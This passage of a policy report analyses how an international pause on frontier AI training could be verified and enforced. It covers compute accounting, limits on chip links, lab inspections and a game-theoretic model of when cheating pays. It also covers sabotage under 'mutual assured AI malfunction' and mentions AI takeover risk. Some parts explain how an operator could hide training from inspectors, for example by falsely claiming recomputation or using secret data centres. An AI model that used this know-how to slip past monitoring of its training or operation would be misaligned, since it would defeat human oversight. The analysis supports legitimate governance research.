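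Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can be certain that nobody is training a model there if the power is off. But cutting the power would also stop customers from using existing models, so most proposals are designed to let permitted work continue. The usual approach is to account for how the chips are used and show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run.

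A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would use only 3% of what 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days, which is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator would have to account for the other 97%. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a job that officially needs 10²⁵ operations but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who falsely claimed that much repetition could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the treaty's limit.

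Scher and Thiergart suggest several ways to do the accounting.

| Method | What inspectors must see | Main weakness | Time to prepare, estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the links between chips | Cables and network equipment | Some training methods need little communication | Less than a year |
| Comparing power and network use with a recorded pattern | Code at the start, then only measurements | A cheat may disguise training as permitted work | Less than two years |
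| Re-running part of a declared job | Code, data and weights, on a computer that both sides trust | Nobody has built a computer that both sides trust | One to five years |
| A tamper-proof device beside each chip | Reports from the device | Each side may fear that the other has planted a flaw in it | Two to five years |

Limits on the links between chips are the most promising of these methods for an agreement that has to start soon. In ordinary training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, a full update at two bytes per weight is two terabytes and would take more than four hours to send over a link of one gigabit per second. Answering users' questions needs far less capacity, about three megabits per second for 100,000 tokens a second. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links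 inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code.

However, newer training methods let each group work alone for longer before it exchanges updates. The draft treaty treats chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second as one group. A two-terabyte update takes about 11 minutes at that speed, and Parshall finds that the limit does little to hinder distributed training except among the very smallest groups. A much lower limit would hinder cheating more, but it would also interfere with legitimate services that produce images or video.

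Re-running parts of an operator's computing work gives stronger evidence but exposes much more information. The operator keeps a record of the code, the data and regular copies of the model's weights, and a trusted computer repeats short sections to check that the results match. The computer is supposed to report only whether the record is accurate. Both governments would have to believe that it leaks nothing else and that the operator has recorded every job.

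Devices inside or beside the chips could do some of this automatically. A secure processor might count a chip's operations, compare its memory with the operator's records, or stop it from communicating with unapproved chips. A casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for mass production in one to two years, with another year to fit it to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as meters on chips and off-switches, were still at the research stage.

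Engineers are also trying to check compliance without relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate box that records all traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that it can be checked later. By the summer of 2026, a hardware company was building a pilot that combines such network taps with re-running computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

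Amodo is building the H200 pilot, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, but its author has recommended grants to organisations developing it. A system that works on one rack may fail in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to cheat. It would be safer to plan a 2027 agreement around chip counts, limits on links and people reading code.

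### Research that needs few chips

A halt on large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better methods. Scher cites a study of the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations in them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The same threshold can be measured as about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

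A cheat would still need much more compute to test a new idea at full scale and turn it into a frontier model. Inspectors may therefore have the best chance of catching the results of secret research in the large data centres they already watch. Automated tools could scan the code for each training run there and flag unfamiliar methods. This would keep a new method out of all the known large data centres, though a cheat could still use it in a secret one.

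Inspectors would otherwise have to look for people with the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of them at most, few enough that inspectors could interview the most important ones or notice when they disappear from public work. Rewards could encourage insiders to come forward. Scher would model these on the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

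Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project with 100 people would have less than a 2% chance of staying secret for two years, while one with ten people would have a 67% chance. Reports would be rarer in a country that punishes informers harshly, and people who trust each other do not act independently. But team size clearly matters, and AI may make teams much smaller. Scher notes that most AI research currently needs both experts and compute, but that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a cheater will need only compute.

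Some of the other methods have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member has used that right, which suggests governments are reluctant to accuse each other openly. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work at AI companies in the same way. Lie detectors would be much less useful, because scientists have not shown that the devices can reliably screen people.

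Scher thinks that whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements of compliance from several employees would be straightforward to introduce. Of these, Scher thinks whistleblowing and intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. For known companies, Scher prefers software that reviews code, monitors how people use AI models and passes only suspicious cases to a human, though much of this software would need further development. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls that figure speculative. A state project would probably not shrink in that way, because its government would protect its researchers.

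All these methods could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A government that monitors researchers' computers and conversations could use the information against political opponents, and badly designed reviews could block harmless work. Monitoring software on every researcher's laptop carries far more of this risk than a whistleblower hotline, which carries little.

Scher considers secret data centres the largest gap in the catalogue. A small one could be used both to test new ideas and to run the AI systems that generate them.

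### Would auditors be enough?

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown does not have to wait for new technology. Their August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. They could also walk around the data centres and question employees, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this information, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read it.

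Such access would let inspectors check rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips. They could examine the jobs using the most compute to see whether an AI system was running research by itself. They could compare a model's abilities before and after post-training, or read the training tasks to see which skills the company was trying to improve. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough for a slowdown of many years, during which engineers could develop better tools.

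Scher and Thiergart also argue, independently, that more access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The argument is strong for companies that inspectors can enter. Employees could still cheat by keeping a sensitive project out of the usual message channels. But a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a large team, so it would be very hard to hide from inspectors who can see the electricity use, the job records and the staff.

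Secrecy is a bigger problem for the proposal. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can steal AI companies' secrets anyway. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* partly supports this, describing how a country like China could spend years on a single operation that combines hackers, recruited employees and specialists who tamper with hardware. But theft is slow and uncertain. China is four to nine months behind, and the gap would probably be smaller if it already had everything the American companies know, unless its shortage of chips explains the whole gap. Inspectors with full access would remove most of that uncertainty, and they would also learn how a company protects its weights and what work it does for the Pentagon.

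The two governments could reduce the damage by keeping inspectors on site and limiting what the inspectors could send home, or by letting an AI system read the files and report only violations. But then each side would have to trust those arrangements, which would bring back some of the technical problems that Choussat and Khoja wanted to avoid.

Auditors in known companies also can't see a project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by comparing chipmakers' production and sales with the chips that inspectors had seen, and then using satellite images and electricity records. This should work well for new chips, but less well for existing ones, because about a million have no known owner and smugglers have already falsified sales records. An intelligence agency or army could also run a project outside the companies. Whole-lab inspection could therefore support an early slowdown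 that tolerated a small amount of hidden compute, but it could not by itself assure either government that the other had no secret project.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Even a method that works may be unacceptable to the country under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could often reach the same military balance more cheaply by agreeing to build less. But each needs to see enough of the other's weapons to know that the other is complying, and what it sees may help it to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other. Otherwise both will keep arming, even if both would have preferred a deal.

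Information collected to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or potential targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center seminar summary of Vaynman's later work. A government might therefore refuse inspectors even if it intended to keep its promises, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

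The negotiations over a nuclear test ban show what can happen when a state refuses the inspections its rival wants. In the early 1960s, seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would allow no more than three and regarded inspection as a cover for spying. He had some reason to fear this, because the Soviet Union had relatively few long-range missiles and much to lose if the United States found them. The two sides instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and continued to test underground.

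Under the New START treaty of 2010, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's missile bases up to 18 times a year. On some visits, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape, so they learned very little about the design. Satellites had also been photographing the bases for decades, so the visits revealed few new targets. This supports part of Choussat and Khoja's case, because a state gives up less by allowing inspections when its rival already knows most of what the inspectors would see.

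States can also withdraw permission to inspect. Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Still, an analysis in *War on the Rocks* finds that countries have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, provided they could balance transparency against secrecy.

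That balance is harder to find for AI than for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines the problem that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same chips can answer customers' questions, analyse satellite pictures for an army or train a forbidden model, so inspectors checking for forbidden training may have to see the commercial and military work too. AI secrets are also easier to carry away than warheads, because an inspector who reads about a better training method can remember it and use it at home.

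The United States would probably worry more than China about inspectors learning how its companies build AI, because those companies have more methods worth copying. China might worry more about giving a complete list of its data centres to a country that already restricts its supply of chips and could attack the sites in a war. Both could more easily accept chip counts and limits on how chips are connected, which reveal little about how anyone builds a model. Those checks suit a ban on large training runs, but a rule against AI systems doing AI research would require inspectors to see what the systems are working on, and neither government has yet let a rival see anything so valuable.

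## How long a pause could hold before cheating pays

Inspections protect a pause only if they uncover cheating while the other country still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long this response window might be. Gan argues that the window shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips, so a country that starts cheating late can move faster than one that starts early. The paper's dates come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the model helps identify what would make a pause last longer.

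### How a follower gains ground

The model has a leader and a follower, which here stand for the United States and China. Each has a stock of compute, K, that grows as

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

where t is the time in months and K₀ is the compute at the start. Compute therefore doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it to train models. The leader's capability, F, rises each month by

φ(F) × (x × K)^½

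where x is the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, and φ(F) is the help researchers get from their current models. Because of the power of ½, four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. F is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. φ rises tenfold between those points, and a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

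The follower's capability, F_B, rises each month by

*a* × 2^(t/12) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its initial speed depends on *a*, and that speed doubles every year as compute grows and rises further as the follower's models improve. The part after the plus sign is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap by learning from the leader. In Gan's scenario, δ is 10.6%.

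### If one country stops alone

A follower that is six months behind would need more than six months to catch a leader that halted. Suppose the gap is six points and the follower gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Once the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 0.4 points a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. The first three points take 3.8 months and the last three take 8.2. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

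T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. In this example u is 4 and δ is 13.3%, so T is about 12 months.

Gan's scenario also gives 12 months, but that figure is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time and calculated that 81% of the follower's initial progress must then come from diffusion, or learning from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, they would catch up sooner. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to need only about six months, which is how long a follower takes in Gan's model if it learns nothing from the leader.

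Even a pause by one country makes the world much safer in this scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety work. This result relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the monthly risk at any given capability by nearly two-thirds, a rate Gan chose to match another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers. The second is that the first country to reach F = 1 ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against its rival. If the follower's programme continues instead, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

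A leader could also slow down without stopping. It would stay ahead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, that would take only 0.85% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the follower would end up right behind, leaving the leader no time to respond to a surprise.

Some domestic rules could make the world less safe. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows a company whenever its work becomes too dangerous. This rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when it has no rival, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing, because the leader slows down when models are most powerful and the follower catches up with equally dangerous ones. A rule that researchers may use only older models raises the global risk to 87%. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of this kind,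 though its effect would depend on how long the wait is.

The AI Futures Project proposed both types of rule and particularly wants to slow the late stages, when AI could help most with safety research. Gan's result is a good reason to doubt that plan if China keeps racing. Another of the project's proposals does better in the model. If the leader always spends 5% of its compute on capability research, 25% on safety and the rest on serving customers, global risk falls to 41%.

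The leader could also try to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3, because the follower would still have its existing chips. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States should slow AI development even if China does not. American companies would have less for Chinese rivals to copy or steal, they could improve their security in the meantime, and they could speed up again if China came too close. The project concedes that this would probably give the United States a year or so of extra time at most.

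### Why both would sign and both would want to cheat

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27% with a 12-month joint pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36 months. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

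Gan uses a separate game with its own made-up values to test whether governments would keep such an agreement. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one develops AI while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

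| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, but could gain a further 0.7 by cheating successfully. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs a penalty for cheating. If one country cheats, the other restarts its own programme, which leaves the cheat with a race worth 1.0. The threat is believable because the honest country prefers a race to pausing alone, which is worth 0.6.

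The penalty works only if inspectors find the cheating in time. Let *m* be the number of findings a month that inspectors would make on average if a country were cheating, and *w* the response window in months. The window is the time the cheat needs to draw level, minus the time the other country needs to restart. The chance of catching the cheat within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than a race, and honesty is worth 1.5 more. Cheating therefore does not pay if

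e^(−*mw*) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. So *m* cannot exceed 0.0556, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

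### The window shrinks

The gap in capability does not change during a joint pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute. The table shows how this makes cheating harder to deter, assuming that the honest country can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
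| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

In Gan's example, catch-up time passes the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. An observer who compared only the countries' best models would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

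This standard of deterrence is low. At the start of the pause, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of succeeding, and would hold back only because the gamble was not quite worth it. A government that feared losing control of its future would want a better chance of stopping a cheat. Yet the most monitoring either country would buy gives only a 49% chance of catching one in time, even on the first day. Monitoring would have to cost about 70% less for that chance to reach 90%.

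The calculation also gives inspectors a target for how quickly to find a hidden site. Parshall's search of electricity records is meant to find one within two years. If finding one took two years on average, monitoring would deter cheating until about month 10.

### What would move the deadline

Gan recalculates the last date on which the agreement holds under different conditions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
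|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Without equal safety research, the follower learns how to make AI safe only half as fast as the leader. An agreement that required both countries to do the same amount of this research, and let inspectors check it, would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Each country would be willing to pay more for monitoring and would have less to gain from cheating. The critical window would shrink to 5.44 months.

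Restarting quickly matters almost as much. The engineering may not take long, since OpenAI resumed its most advanced training after an 11-day halt in September. But a government would first have to decide that the evidence of cheating was good enough. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas intelligence about a secret data centre is rarely so clear.

The month 31.8 result depends partly on the 36-month length Gan sets for the pause. By month 31.8, a cheat would have too little time to catch up before both countries were due to restart. By the same reasoning, a pause due to end after 25 months could last its full term even at the original monitoring cost, because anyone who started cheating after month 18.9 would run out of time. A cheat could still gain a head start for the restart, which Gan's game leaves out. Even so, a fixed end date makes a pause easier to sustain,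 which favours Finke's expiring limits over an open-ended halt.

A pause is hardest for near-equal rivals. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and even this leader and follower could start an agreement. If the countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead from the first day. An agreement then makes sense only if winning takes more than a small lead. If winning takes a lead equal to 12 months' progress at full speed, the pause holds until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, the pause cannot start.

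A small American lead may not make a pause easier to arrange, because it would leave Washington less time to react if Beijing cheated.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold each year, but it may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated about that growth for OpenAI alone, but found that the world's stock only tripled in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate for frontier training runs, fivefold a year, but companies achieve some of that by training for longer. The stock of chips is the better measure here because a cheating government could draw on chips from many companies. If compute doubled every nine months, refitting Gan's equations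 to the same lead and catch-up time would move the deadline from month 18.9 to about month 27.

The assumption about China's own research matters more and probably makes the deadline too late. Gan assumes that the follower does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, and the United Nations figures imply that China has about a fifth as much supercomputing power as the United States. In Gan's alternative cases, a follower at 7% catches up in 9.1 months, and the pause holds until month 8. At 18%, it catches up in 7.6 months, and the pause holds only until month 2.5. Gan's low figure could be right if Chinese companies get much less research out of each chip than American ones do, but they have trained good models with remarkably little compute.

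On the other hand, Gan assumes that a cheating country runs its whole normal programme in secret, which would be nearly impossible if inspectors were counting chips. Suppose China could hide only 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A would tolerate. Its secret research would run at about 12% of normal speed, because speed depends on the square root of compute. By Gan's equations, China would need about 24 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the deadline would move to about month 55, close to the full five years of Plan A's pause. If China could hide 10%, the deadline would be about month 39.

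This correction outweighs the doubt about China's research. Even with a fifth of the American compute, China could do less research on 1.5% of its chips than Gan's follower does on all of its own. The figures still assume that hidden compute grows as fast as the rest, which would be difficult if inspectors registered new chips at the factory. The length of a pause therefore depends heavily on how completely inspectors can count chips, so the million or so chips without a known owner are a serious problem.

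The 75% chance of catastrophe is much less well supported than any of the compute estimates. The AI Futures Project gave it "for the sake of example", as the risk of an AI takeover if development ran at full speed. Gan's estimates of how much safer a pause would make the world depend on it, but the main deadline does not, because the game uses lower risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, racing looks so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart development after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement becomes workable at month 6.1, then fails at month 10.4.

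A lower risk does not make the pause last longer either. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable, but the pause is worth so little that it holds only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month result therefore applies to a middle case, in which leaders fear a race enough to pay for inspectors but would still restart development if someone cheated.

Gan says the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and it seems too high if it means money. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up about a third of the value of cooperating, while real inspectors would cost very little compared with what countries spend on AI. But Gan leaves out what inspectors might learn about a country's secrets and vulnerable sites, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If each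 country considered this exposure a loss as large as the cost of monitoring, the combined loss would be twice that cost and neither would sign.

It is also unclear what a follower would gain by overtaking a leader that had stopped. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen models, yet the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches F = 1 first, at month 39.6, because it has far more compute and the follower has nobody left to copy. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead, perhaps by breaking into its rival's military networks. If winning means finishing first, this follower has little reason to cheat, and the risk that it will do so largely stops limiting how long the pause can hold. This reasoning does not apply to a leader that cheats. Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond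 to one. If that time also shrank as compute grew, the pause could fail at month 12.4.

Under all these changes, a secret programme that starts later is still faster than one that starts earlier, as long as compute keeps growing. The specific numbers of months depend on invented values, so nobody should write them into a treaty.

### Would limiting chip production help?

By Gan's equations, if both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted.

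Governments could get most of this benefit by holding chip production steady, without closing the factories. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, that year's production was about 60% of the present stock. Two more years at that rate would bring the stock to a little over twice its present size, whereas under Gan's assumption it would be 16 times as large. If the follower's stock grew at the same rate as the world's, its catch-up time after two years would still be nearly 12 months instead of 5.74. Chipmakers would also find a limit on production easier to accept than a shutdown.

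A limit on chip production would also make the end of a pause safer. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because developers could use it all for a very fast burst of progress once the agreement collapsed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already allows for such a limit. But a limit on world production would not be enough if one country could buy a growing share of the chips, so each country would need its own limit. Those national limits would preserve the American advantage in compute, which would make them harder for China to accept.

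Better algorithms would also speed up a secret programme. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed stock of chips would become more useful almost as fast as Gan assumes compute grows. Limits on chip production would therefore add much less time to a pause without limits on research, which are harder to check.

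## How cheats and hold-outs could be restrained

A potential cheat will be deterred only if it expects the other parties to act when inspectors find a breach. In Gan's model, the honest country responds by resuming development. Governments also have harsher options, though most are slower or more likely to start a war.

| Response | Who could do it | How soon it would hurt | Danger of escalation |
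|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Any party with frontier developers | Weeks to restart, months to matter | Low at first, but the race is back on |
| Ending access to cloud services | Mainly the United States, whose companies own most large clouds | Hours or days | Low |
| Ending sales of chips and chipmaking tools | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Months to years | Low to moderate |
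| Sanctions on trade, banks and travel | Large economies | Months to years | Moderate |
| Sabotage by hackers or agents | States with strong intelligence services | Days, if they already have access | High |
| Attack on data centres | Any state within range | Hours | Very high between nuclear powers |

Closing cloud accounts would stop a small state that rents its compute, but not a government that runs a secret project in its own data centres. A chip embargo would take longer to have an effect, because the cheat would keep the chips it has. If a country's stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, a year without new chips would leave it with 38% of the compute it had expected. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the country's research would still run at 62% of the expected speed.

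Sanctions are also slow, and the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and Washington soon negotiated a truce.

Sabotage can take effect quickly but may not achieve much. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track training closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone corrupts a run. It also estimates that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. If saboteurs destroyed 11% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, a training run the size of GPT-5's would take about 21 days instead of 19.

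Drones and missiles can do far more damage, as two wars showed in 2026. In March, Iran struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banking and payments failed. In September, Amazon gave up trying to restore data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

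In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, and then one owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, the Yandex sites housed all of that company's working supercomputers. Neither company has said whether its supercomputers survived. Sanctions would make lost chips hard to replace, so sanctions and strikes reinforce each other. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and a peacetime attack on an American or Chinese data centre could easily start a war.

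### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects even without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

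Like Aschenbrenner, they assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. That state could also lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so rivals would see an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival. Those rivals could disable the project, and a government that expected this would hold back. Sabotage might begin with secret interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

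MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that states discuss what would provoke sabotage, open their projects to inspection and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panic.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a state can improve its AI in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state crosses at least one clear line when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

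But that threat only requires rivals to refrain from something extraordinary, whereas AI companies automate a little more of their research every month. METR already attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, yet it is hard to name a day in 2026 when a foreign government should have intervened.

A project might also be too scattered or too well hidden to disable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, and that protecting it all would slow a racing state down.

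Their answer is convincing for an open race. During a pause, however, a cheat would probably use a secret site with tens of thousands of chips, which its rival might never find. Destroying only some of a country's chips would also achieve less than it seems to, because under Gan's square-root rule a country that lost three-quarters of them would still do research at half its previous speed.

A government could also attack by mistake. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI strength the way they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections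 by threatening sabotage, but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim may not be able to tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage deters a project no matter who poses it. Even if so, the victim could still retaliate against the wrong country. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. If Russia did so during a joint pause and Washington blamed Beijing, the pause would probably collapse.

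It is also unclear how the United States would respond to theft or sabotage of its AI. Its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring such theft or sabotage a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan and a short public warning.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. But Delaney counts China as acting only if its attacks delay American AI by six months, so the first two estimates already imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is better understood as the chance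 that China causes this delay and the United States then backs down.

MIRI's most serious objection to MAIM is that sabotage usually only delays a project, which may not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. During a pause, a delay could be enough, because setting a cheat back by six months would give the honest country six more months to respond by restarting its own programme. A treaty would also define a violation, and it could set the threshold early, at large groups of chips, as MIRI recommends. For both reasons, MAIM is more promising as a way to enforce a pause than as a substitute for one.

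MAIM would still conflict with good security. Delaney suggests that its supporters might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and disrupt it. But those rivals could then also steal the model weights. If projects instead became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider that situation dangerously unstable.

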